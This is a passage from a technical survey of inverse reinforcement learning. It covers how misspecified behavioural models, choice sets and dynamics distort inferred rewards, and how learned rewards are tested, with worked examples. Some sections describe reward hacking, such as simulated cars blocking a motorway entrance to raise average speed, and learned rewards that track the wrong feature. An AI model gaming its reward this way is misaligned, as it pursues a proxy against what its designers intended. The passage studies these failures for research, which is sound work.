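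In experiments, small errors in the observer's model of the agent consistently led to small errors in the inferred reward, which is a better result than these bounds guarantee. In one set, simulated agents crossed a grid with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed neither bias and inferred the value of the goal. In another set, the observer inferred the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

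In a test with human data, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer started with a model that assumed near-optimal play, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position fell.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. Each experiment inferred only one number, and the model of the human players improved by moving directly towards the policy that generated the data, a direction that researchers refining a model of human behaviour don't know. The starting error can also be serious. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming softmax choice harmed inference far more than differences between types of irrationality did when the observer knew the type.

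### Mistaking which options the agent had

An observer who correctly models how an agent chooses can still be wrong about which options it is choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

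One study simulated errors about which options a person could choose from, using four grids with lava and a goal. For each type of error, it compared an observer who had the wrong set of options with one who had the right set. Median regret was always zero, so the mistake often made no difference to the resulting policy. Mean regret was much higher, at 2.06, when the best option was unavailable to the person and the person's set and the observer's set each contained options that the other lacked. The worst case in that situation was 24.7. When the observer's set contained all the person's real options plus a better one, mean regret was 0.23.

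The worst errors happen when the person has only bad options. Suppose someone who wants to avoid lava has only two routes, both long and through lava, and takes the slightly better one. The observer doesn't know about the other route and thinks that shorter routes with less lava were available. The chosen route is the worst of the routes the observer considers, so the observer infers that the person wants to spend time in lava.

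Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors about the options cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options and the observer is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. Real errors may well be lopsided, since an observer can easily overlook that a person failed to notice something. In a test of one plausible human bias, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, regret was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst situation less likely, although the peanut example shows that it can still mislead the observer.

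### Learning from an expert under different dynamics

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner whose environment works differently from the expert's, such as a self-driving car that learns from someone driving another model. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL to match how often the expert visits each state. Compared with learning from an expert under the learner's own dynamics, the mismatch changes the true value of the learned policy by at most

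$$\frac{\gamma\, \max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d$$

Here $d$ is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, a one-percentage-point difference in how often an action slips gives $d = 0.02$ and a possible loss of 1.8.

In their example, an expert can aim for a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or a bad one that gives −1. It always aims for the good state but slips into the bad one 10 per cent of the time. A learner that never slips can match these visits only by deliberately choosing the bad state 10 per cent of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected discounted return is then 7.2, whereas always choosing the good state would give it 9.

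Viano and colleagues reduce this problem by training the learner with an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. The learner can then attribute the expert's bad outcomes to the opponent. In the example, the loss disappears if the opponent takes control 10 per cent of the time. In grid experiments, this method performed better than standard IRL as the expert's environment became noisier, but sometimes did slightly worse when there was little noise. Choosing how often the opponent intervenes requires a rough idea of how much the dynamics differ.

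### Where the pessimistic and reassuring theorems differ

| | Rewards the observer considers | What counts as error | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate, on discount and dynamics | All reward functions | Distance between rankings of policies | The worst reward that fits |
| Hong and colleagues, second theorem | A family with a single best fit | Squared distance between parameters | The average over possible recordings |
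| Viano and colleagues | Rewards that depend only on the state | True value of the learned policy | The policy the method learns |

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for comparing parameters, which has the same flaws as comparing rewards number by number. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and don't establish when strong log-concavity holds.

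These last two objections point to the main disagreement. The pessimistic proofs about discount factors and dynamics rely on changing the reward without changing the behaviour, as P′ does. Such a change leaves the log-probability of every action constant, so strong log-concavity cannot hold. An observer who only wants to find a landing pad does not consider rewards like P′, so there are no huge rewards for a small error in the discount factor to magnify. An observer who fits a separate number to every transition does consider them, and is therefore vulnerable to such errors.

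As with ambiguity, the observer therefore needs a good reason to believe the true reward belongs to a restricted family. Skalse and Abate's guarantee about the inferred reward also requires the behavioural model to be robust within that family. But restricting the search doesn't help if the restriction is wrong. An observer who assumes that only the landing pad matters will still report a position for it when the pilot is trying to save fuel.

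The bound from Viano and colleagues is compatible with the pessimistic theorems because it concerns only the learned policy, not whether the inferred reward would correctly rank two other policies. The bound from Hong and colleagues does not guarantee good performance in a new environment either. They measured error in the reward's parameters, since they could not bound the loss without knowing where the reward would be used, because some dynamics turn even a small disagreement between rewards into a large one.

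## Controlled experiments in which the true reward is known

The theorems on wrong behavioural models describe worst cases, or averages under conditions that are hard to check. To measure the errors in practice, researchers choose a reward, train or program an agent to pursue it, and give an inference method only the agent's behaviour. They then compare the inferred reward with the one they chose.

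This design doesn't work with people, because nobody can look up a person's true reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan point out that asking people doesn't solve this. Inferring rewards from people's reports requires assumptions about how those reports go wrong, which is the original problem again. Most of these experiments therefore use simulated agents, and any "human" biases are programmed in.

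### Four scores that can disagree

The simplest score compares the inferred reward directly with the true one, using a correlation or a distance such as EPIC or STARC. In a retraining test, researchers freeze the inferred reward, train a policy on it from scratch and measure how much true reward that policy collects. A transfer test does the same after a change in the dynamics. Researchers can also combine the inferred reward with a behavioural model and check how well the two together predict what the agent does.

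These scores can rank the same rewards differently. Suppose the true reward in the five cells is P and the agent chooses by softmax with $\beta = 1$. Two inferred rewards match P except in cell 3, where one gives −5 and the other gives 1.01.

| Inferred reward | Correlation with P | True value of a new policy from cell 2 | The same, if the step from cell 3 to 4 fails half the time | Predicted chance of a step right from cell 2 |
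|---|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | 1.00 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.60 |
| P with −5 in cell 3 | 0.42 | 8.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| P with 1.01 in cell 3 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

The reward with −5 has the lowest correlation but trains a perfect policy, because crossing cell 3 once is still worthwhile. It fails the transfer test because the agent now expects to spend two steps in cell 3, so it stays in cell 2. The reward with 1.01 trains an agent that stops one cell short and collects no true reward. This reward still predicts the next step almost perfectly, because cells 3 and 4 lie in the same direction.

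An attacker who only needs to predict the victim's next step could safely use the reward with 1.01, but a helper who wants to finish the task could not. Prediction also tests the behavioural model, not just the reward. An observer who has the true reward but assumes the agent is exactly optimal will predict a step to the right every time, even though the agent steps to the right only 60 per cent of the time.

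### A moved wall and an ant with two weak legs

In the best-known transfer tests, Fu and colleagues (2017) trained expert policies on known rewards and hid those rewards from their new method, adversarial IRL. The smallest test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only actions taken in one particular state earned a reward. When they restricted the inferred reward to depend only on the state, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on the inferred reward under entirely new dynamics was optimal. Without the restriction, the method recovered the advantage of each action, and a policy trained on those advantages under the new dynamics was only slightly better than random.

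In a larger test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrations went round the left side of a wall, and the researchers then changed the maze so that the only way through was on the right. Only the reward learned by the state-only version of adversarial IRL consistently produced policies that reached the goal. The other rewards favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked.

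The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait. According to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this made the affected joints about 150 times harder to move. Averaged over five runs, a policy trained on the state-only inferred reward scored 130.3. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8, and an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories scored about −44.

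So the inferred reward had captured something about running forwards that the copied policy had not. However, the policy trained on it scored only 41 per cent of the 315.5 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour from their rewards as optimal or near-optimal, which is generous given this result.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8, about the same as the expert, while the state-only version scored 891.9. The true reward includes a penalty for strong control inputs, which a state-only reward cannot represent directly, and this may explain part of the gap.

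Later researchers had trouble repeating the transfer results. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that a rerun of adversarial IRL on the disabled ant did not match the published performance. *OPIRL* (2021) repeats the maze test with a new method and reports that the other IRL methods it compared did not train near-optimal policies once the maze changed. The original experiments show that a reward can transfer where a policy doesn't, but they are weaker evidence that adversarial IRL reliably learns rewards that transfer.

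### Simulated human biases

The experts in those tests were close to optimal. Chan and colleagues studied suboptimal demonstrators, which they created by changing one part of the planning equation at a time. A short-sighted agent plans only a few steps ahead, an optimistic one overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and one with an illusion of control treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are. Other agents gave too much weight to losses or valued an experience mainly by its best moment.

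These agents acted in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Three states could each have one of four rewards, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and calculated an exact posterior over the 64. Chan and colleagues scored the posterior by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer who considered all 64 equally likely would score $\log 64 = 4.16$.

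When the observer knew the bias, biased agents were often more informative than rational ones. Every type of bias except the one based on losses and gains had some setting that improved inference. In a 5-by-5 grid, for example, a rational agent always took a detour round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whatever the smaller one was worth. An agent that planned five steps ahead went to the smaller reward if it was worth anything at all, so its route revealed whether that reward had any value.

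Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving simulator, where a driver had to merge between two cars. The driver had one of four rewards, so assigning them equal probability would give a log loss of $\log 4 = 1.386$.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Normalised return from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
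| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver with the longest horizon behaved much the same under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing. The last two columns come from a different method, which returns a single best estimate, and they show how the scores can disagree. With a horizon of seven, the inferred weights were badly wrong but still produced a return of 0.856, and the highest return came from the second most accurate weights.

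An observer who assumed the wrong bias, treating biased agents as softmax choosers, could infer the reward less accurately than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For instance, a short-sighted agent in the grid may walk to a poor reward because it cannot see the better one, and the softmax observer then concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal.

An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that better models of behaviour lead to better inferred rewards, although in both studies the observer searched a small family of rewards that contained the true one.

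### Learning how a demonstrator goes wrong

An observer who doesn't know the bias could try to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes softmax choice cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

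Shah and colleagues represented the demonstrator's planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated updates of a planning algorithm. It takes a grid and a reward and returns a policy. They tested two ways of using it:

1. If the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks, it trains the network to reproduce the demonstrator's policies there. It then freezes the network and, for each new task, adjusts the reward until the network's output matches the observed policy.
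2. If the observer knows no rewards, it assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It pulls the network towards optimal planning, and then learns the network and the rewards together.

The assumption in the second procedure is there to rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner.

Learning the agent's bias gave better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. In 2019, an exact planner with a slightly wrong bias was therefore the better choice, even when the observer already knew some of the rewards.

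In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) removed the planner and trained a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using many tasks in which both were known. One part of the network condenses a set of trajectories into a short description of the task, and another uses this description to predict the reward of any state. On the grid tasks from the 2019 study, with about 5,000 known pairs of policies and rewards, this method recovered nearly all the available reward for all six kinds of demonstrator, with and without added noise. It matched or beat the procedure with known rewards in every condition. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that learning the planner was the difficult part of the earlier method.

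The same study included experiments with a simulated robot arm. The training data covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. A policy scored 1 if it reached the goal exactly and 0 if it ended as far away as it began. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

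In other tests the arm reached for a point offset from the goal, or in the most extreme case for the goal's mirror image. The method worked well with these demonstrators, because a consistent error still identifies the goal. Tasks with known rewards can therefore answer questions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be answered from behaviour alone, including whether an agent is seeking something or avoiding it.

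The method assumes that the new demonstrator goes wrong in the same way as the ones in the training data. This is reasonable for one person doing many similar jobs, but an observer of an unfamiliar agent has no such data, and an agent that wants to mislead the observer could behave normally in the known tasks. The method also needs a lot of labels. When Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each, the score on the pick-and-place task fell from 0.78 to 0.02 for demonstrations that circled a wrong position. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a new policy might go, the inferred reward was sometimes high in the wrong places, and the policy went there.

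### Rewards that track the wrong feature

A learned reward can match the true one on all the recorded data and still depend on the wrong thing. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for this problem in rewards learned by regression. They trained a neural network directly on the true reward of each recorded step, which should be easier than inferring the reward from behaviour, as IRL must.

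In one task, an agent moved through a grid to a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for reaching the block and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues measured how sensitive the learned reward was to each pixel, and found that it depended little on the image from before the move. This was odd, because once the agent covers the block, only the earlier image shows where the block was. They guessed that the network had instead learned to give a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible.

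To test the inferred reward, they drew images that could not occur in the task. The inferred reward was close to 1 when they erased the block, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they added a second block and moved the agent onto the first.

New policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward in a grid with two goal blocks, one of which is always visible, even though one would expect the reward to fail there. The learned reward was roughly 0 for reaching a block and slightly lower for every other step, so reaching a block was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues say it would be disastrous to add an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it, because an agent with the learned reward would head for that object.

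The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network had learned to use the score display, which changes at the moment of reward. Removing the display made the network's output much noisier, and the return of policies trained on that output fell from 712 to 540. But the return of policies trained on the true reward fell even more, from 1,746 to 934, so it is hard to attribute the first drop to the missing feature. Examining a reward can show which features it uses, but not whether those features will still track the goal in a new environment.

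Rewards written as code are easier to examine. In January 2026, Sapora and colleagues reported new results for GRACE, which uses a language model to search for such programs. On BabyAI, a set of tasks in small grid worlds, GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task, while a neural imitation method used 2,000.

| Task | Success with the true reward | Success with GRACE | Success with the imitation method |
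|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Pick up an object by its location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Sapora and colleagues also tested each program on held-out recordings, and on every BabyAI task it separated expert states from other states perfectly. But agents trained on the program for matching doors succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward, so perfect separation doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In another case, agents trained on an inferred program slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward, probably because the true reward was sparse and harder to learn from.

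The BabyAI results also depend on the outside knowledge that episodes end on success. Sapora and colleagues therefore counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a good state. This gives the method the goal's place in the recording, which an observer of an animal or a rival usually has to work out.

On simulated robots, where this shortcut was not available, GRACE's rewards produced scores fairly close to those from the true rewards. The ant scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on which language model wrote the code, compared with 6,239 with the true reward. A humanoid robot scored 5,809 or 5,921, compared with 6,455 with the true reward. Two older methods scored slightly over 6,500 on the humanoid with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reading the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state.

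### Training a new policy from scratch

Many methods train a reward and a policy together, and researchers often judge the reward by how well that policy performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show why this can mislead. They learned rewards from simulated preferences between pairs of short trajectories, not by IRL. They trained each reward alongside a policy, the sampler, which supplied the trajectories. They then froze the reward, used it to train a new, randomly initialised policy, the relearner, and scored both policies with the true reward.

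An experiment on HalfCheetah varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from a total of one million steps to eight million. For each total, the experiment used ten learned rewards and trained five relearners on each. More sampler training made the samplers better and the relearners worse. With eight million steps, nearly all the compared trajectories were good, so the reward model had little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. The sampler no longer needed this information, but the relearners did because they started from scratch.

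In a smaller experiment, an agent received reward for staying in one of two rooms, and the samplers rarely visited the other. The neural network sometimes produced falsely high rewards in parts of that other room where it had no data. Many relearners found these false peaks and collected almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained networks removed most of the peaks, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, although the samplers themselves had hardly changed.

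The evidence comes from simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues did not see the effect of longer practice in their small grid environments. Still, adversarial IRL also trains a reward and a policy together, so a good policy at the end of training is equally weak evidence that its reward is right. However, McKinney and colleagues note that relearners trained on rewards from *f-IRL* matched the expert, so IRL can pass the test.

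A designer who already has a rough reward may need much less data than one who starts from nothing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed reward written by a person and learn a correction to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one copied from existing practice.
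3. Fit a correction to the preferences, changing as little as possible where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where it ranked a pair wrongly, lower the reward of the worse trajectory in preference to raising that of the better one.
4. Add the correction to the original reward and repeat.

They tested the method on four tasks whose flawed rewards were known to cause bad behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, a reward for high average speed led automated cars to block a motorway entrance so that nobody else could join. The other tasks involved pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a grid. The method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, on all four tasks, and it usually needed fewer comparisons.

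The repaired rewards also passed a retraining test with new random seeds. Longer training gave the same or better results for traffic and the pandemic, but for insulin the true performance eventually fell. A repaired reward can therefore work for the amount of optimisation used during its repair but fail under more. The preferences in these tests were simulated from the true reward, so they contained random errors but none of the consistent biases that misled the observer in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

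### Scoring a reward without the true one

All of these tests use the true reward to score the result. In practice an observer needs some other evidence.

One way to test an inferred reward is to ask a person to rank trajectories and check whether the reward ranks them in the same order. Muslimani and colleagues introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A later paper calls it Trajectory Alignment Consistency. It uses Kendall's tau-b, which counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by a total adjusted for ties. The score runs from −1 to 1.

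The five paths from cell 2 that we compared under P and Q form ten pairs. The two rewards agree on the order of seven pairs and disagree on none, while P gives equal values to both paths in the other three. The score is $7/\sqrt{7 \times 10} = 0.84$. In a user study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people who designed rewards using this score produced policies that succeeded more often and reported a 30 per cent lower workload, though they still revised their designs about 40 times.

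If the only ranking available is that one group of trajectories is better than another, very different rewards can all get a perfect score. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues try to get more information from the same data. To compute their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, they build an ordered series of policies between the worse group and the better one, then check whether the candidate reward ranks the whole series correctly.

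1. Collect pairs of trajectories that start in the same state, one preferred and one rejected. Assume that the preferred ones come from an expert who is optimal under the unknown true reward.
2. Estimate the expert's action values $Q_E(s,a)$ from the preferred trajectories, with a method that doesn't need the reward.
3. Train a policy $\pi_1$ to copy the rejected trajectories.
4. Repeatedly move the policy towards actions that the expert values more:

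$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(Q_E(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

5. Keep several policies that are roughly evenly spaced in estimated value, from the rejected policy to the expert.
6. Run each of these policies from each starting state and add up its discounted rewards under the candidate reward.
7. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the resulting order and the order of the ladder, and average it over the starting states.

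A score of 1 means that the candidate reward always assigns higher reward to policies closer to the expert. The method doesn't train a policy on each candidate, so a training failure cannot make a good reward look bad. It does need an environment or simulator to run the ladder of policies.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must find a key and open a door. They compared the true reward with a shaped copy, two versions that added a bonus for an irrelevant second goal, and an uninformative reward, which was constant in DoorKey and random in HalfCheetah.

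| Candidate reward | Trajectory score, both tasks | Policy score, DoorKey | Policy score, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The new score gives different values to rewards that have the same trajectory score. However, its value of −0.94 for a constant reward in DoorKey is suspicious, because a constant reward contains no information and should score about zero. The −0.94 probably comes from the length of the episodes, since better policies finish sooner and collect a positive constant fewer times. If so, a constant of −1 would score about 0.94. Wang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a reward leaves the score unchanged, but this does not always hold when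 episodes differ in length.

The assumption of an optimal expert is a bigger problem. In both tests the preferred trajectories came from an agent trained to a high standard on the true reward, so the assumption was nearly true by design. Suppose instead that the true reward is 3 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4, and that the demonstrator always walks past cell 3 to cell 4. From cell 2, this walk is worth 10.8, while stopping in cell 3 would be worth 27. The rejected policy steps right only a tenth of the time in cells 2 and 3 and is worth 9.7, so the preference for the walk is correct.

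Suppose a simplified ladder has five policies, which step right in those two cells with probabilities 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and stay in cell 4 once they arrive. Their true values are 9.7, 11.18, 11.16, 10.96 and 10.8. From the third policy on, each is worse than the one before because it spends less time in cell 3. The rank correlation between ladder position and true value is exactly zero, so the true reward scores 0. Reward P is wrong about cell 3, but its ranking of the policies matches the ladder perfectly, so it scores 1. With a flawed expert, the score therefore measures agreement with what the expert did, and the true reward can score lower than a false one.

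The ladder can be wrong even when the expert is optimal. Wang and colleagues state that every update in step 4 improves the policy's true value from every state, but there are counterexamples. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1, or move on to a second choice between 2 and 0. The expert moves on and takes the 2. The rejected policy moves on with probability 0.5 and then takes the 2 with probability 0.001, so it is worth about 0.50. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, one update raises the first probability to 0.73 but the second only to 0.007, which lowers the policy's value to 0.28. This happens because the update uses the expert's values, which are calculated as if the expert will also make the next choice. The scores of 0.98 and 0.99 for the true reward suggest that this caused little trouble in the two test tasks.

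Wang and colleagues warn that a high score validates a reward only within the range of the trajectories supplied. If P is the true reward and the expert walks straight to cell 4, the two faulty rewards from the start of this section, with −5 and 1.01 in cell 3, both rank the five-policy ladder perfectly. Yet one of them fails the transfer test and the other trains an agent that never reaches cell 4. Adding a policy that walks to cell 3 and stays there would reveal the fault in the reward with 1.01. A policy that never leaves cell 2 would reveal the fault in the reward with −5, which ranks that policy above the three slowest on the ladder even though the policy collects no true reward.

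## Data on human decisions, and judging policies by inferred rewards

Researchers who study real people cannot compare an inferred reward with the true one, but they can check whether the inferred reward predicts choices not used to fit it, whether it still predicts well after circumstances change, and whether it agrees with what the people say they want. Ziebart and colleagues did the first kind of check, using unseen taxi trips. That check cannot distinguish between two rewards that produce the same behaviour. A change in circumstances can, though a suitable change may never have happened. Asking people can also distinguish between them, if people know their own aims and report them accurately.

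### Harold Zurcher's engines

Rust assumed that the monthly cost of running a bus rises linearly with the mileage on its engine, and estimated the slope from 8,156 monthly observations. He could infer the slope from Zurcher's choices only relative to the cost of a new engine, so he used Zurcher's own figures for that cost to convert it into dollars. He estimated that the monthly cost rises by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by $1.70 on the older ones. This difference explained why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines about 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more.

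For the older buses, the fitted model predicted engine replacement at an average of 287,892 miles. The recorded average was 257,336, a gap of less than half the standard deviation of the recorded mileages. This may be partly because the recorded average leaves out five engines that were still running, each with more than 310,000 miles. But Rust had fitted the model to these same buses, so the comparison shows that a simple cost curve can describe Zurcher's decisions but doesn't test whether it can forecast new ones.

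Rust also tested whether Zurcher planned ahead. With all the buses together, a discount factor of 0.9999 fitted clearly better than a factor of zero, under which Zurcher would consider only the current month. But Rust found that the newer and older buses needed different cost curves, and when he tested the two groups separately the evidence was weaker, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in the data as it had reached later researchers and got much the same results from these tests.

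The result also depends on the assumption that costs rise linearly with mileage. When Rust allowed a separate cost for each of 90 mileage bands, the far-sighted and short-sighted models fitted Zurcher's choices exactly equally well, so Rust could not tell them apart from the choices alone. Zurcher's own account supports the far-sighted model. He said that costs rise very slowly with mileage, and the short-sighted model needs them to rise more than twenty times as fast as the far-sighted model does.

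Rust also consulted Zurcher about the shape of the cost curve. Two more flexible curves fitted about equally well but gave different predictions for the few engines with over 300,000 miles. One implied that the monthly chance of replacement would climb sharply, and the other that it would fall. Rust showed Zurcher several versions and asked which best represented his behaviour. Zurcher chose those in which the chance levels off at 7 or 8 per cent. His answer is useful evidence, but Rust used it to choose the model, so it can't also be an independent test.

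Rust also calculated how many engines Zurcher would replace if their price changed. The far-sighted and short-sighted models agree at the actual price but diverge at higher and lower prices. Nobody could check these predictions against the records, because the price had hardly varied.

### Missing observations in medical records

Researchers could question Zurcher, but those who study old hospital records usually cannot question the doctors. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) examines how clinicians treated low blood pressure in intensive care. Each hour, the clinician could give intravenous fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Standard IRL reproduced 63.2 per cent of the decisions when it was given 14 clinical variables and the time, and 54.8 per cent when it was given only the time.

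The unexplained third of decisions could be mistakes, or clinicians may have been responding to things they saw at the bedside that nobody recorded.

Benac and colleagues illustrate the difference with two treatments. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, and each group gets the treatment that suits it. If the record omits blood pressure, conventional IRL will infer that B is better and that the doctors choose badly a quarter of the time.

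This error can make a worse policy look better. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The doctors then score 1 per patient, and a policy of always giving B scores 0.75. An observer who assumes softmax choice and sees the doctors choose B three times as often as A infers that B is worth $\log 3 = 1.10$ more for every patient. The observer therefore calculates that always giving B would score $0.25 \times 1.10 = 0.27$ more per patient than the doctors' practice, when it would score 0.25 less.

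The missing facts are gone, so Benac and colleagues don't try to recover them. They ask how much the reward would have to vary from one patient to another for the recorded actions to look optimal. They first fit one shared reward $\bar R$ by maximum causal entropy IRL and freeze it. They then give each trajectory $n$ its own adjustments:

$$R_n(x,a) = \bar R(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

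Here $x$ is the recorded part of the state. The function $\kappa$ equals 1 at the point $\mu_k$ and decreases with distance from it, so each number $z_{n,k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward for one action near $\mu_k$. The fitting procedure penalises large adjustments. The measure of potentially missing information is the sum of the absolute values of a trajectory's adjustments, averaged over trajectories.

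| Task | What the observer sees | Decisions matched by standard IRL (%) | Matched with adjustments (%) | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one junction | Position | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact, two junctions | Position | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two junctions | Position | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | All but one variable | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
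| Simulated cancer treatment | Time and two variables | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and uninformative variables | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The navigation figures cover only the areas around the junctions, where the hidden facts matter. Elsewhere standard IRL was almost perfect.

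The method chooses each patient's adjustments after seeing how the clinicians treated that patient, and with large enough adjustments it could match every decision. The rise from 63.2 to 89.4 per cent in intensive care is therefore not an improvement in forecasting. The size of the adjustments, shown in the last column, is more informative. In the navigation tasks, where the researchers knew what they had hidden, two hidden facts required adjustments about twice as large as one did. In intensive care, adding uninformative variables hardly changed the size, whereas adding the other variables cut it by more than half.

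The measure still assumes that the experts acted almost optimally given what they knew. If the doctors in the example had chosen A for a quarter of patients through carelessness, the method would have found the same adjustments and attributed them to missing information. Benac and colleagues accept this, and describe their result as the least information that must be missing if the experts are as good as assumed. A large value is therefore a reason to be cautious about using the record to judge a new treatment policy, but it doesn't prove that the clinicians had information the record lacks.

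### The logarithm of a policy as a reward

Even a complete record of a perfect demonstrator may be useless for judging a new policy. Suppose the new policy is to step from cell 2 to cell 3 and stop there. Under reward P it is worth 0, the same as the worst policy. Under reward Q it is worth −2.75, about three quarters of the way from the worst policy (−9.275) to the best (−0.725). An observer who has seen only the faultless walk to cell 4 can't tell whether the new policy is as bad as the worst one or fairly good.

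An observer can compare any two policies without learning which reward is true, provided the demonstrator makes mistakes in a particular way. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy can then stand in for the reward in the comparison.

Their result applies to the maximum causal entropy model, for which Cao and colleagues wrote out every reward that fits. With $\alpha = 1$, and $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$ for the soft value of a state under the true reward $R$, that formula rearranges to

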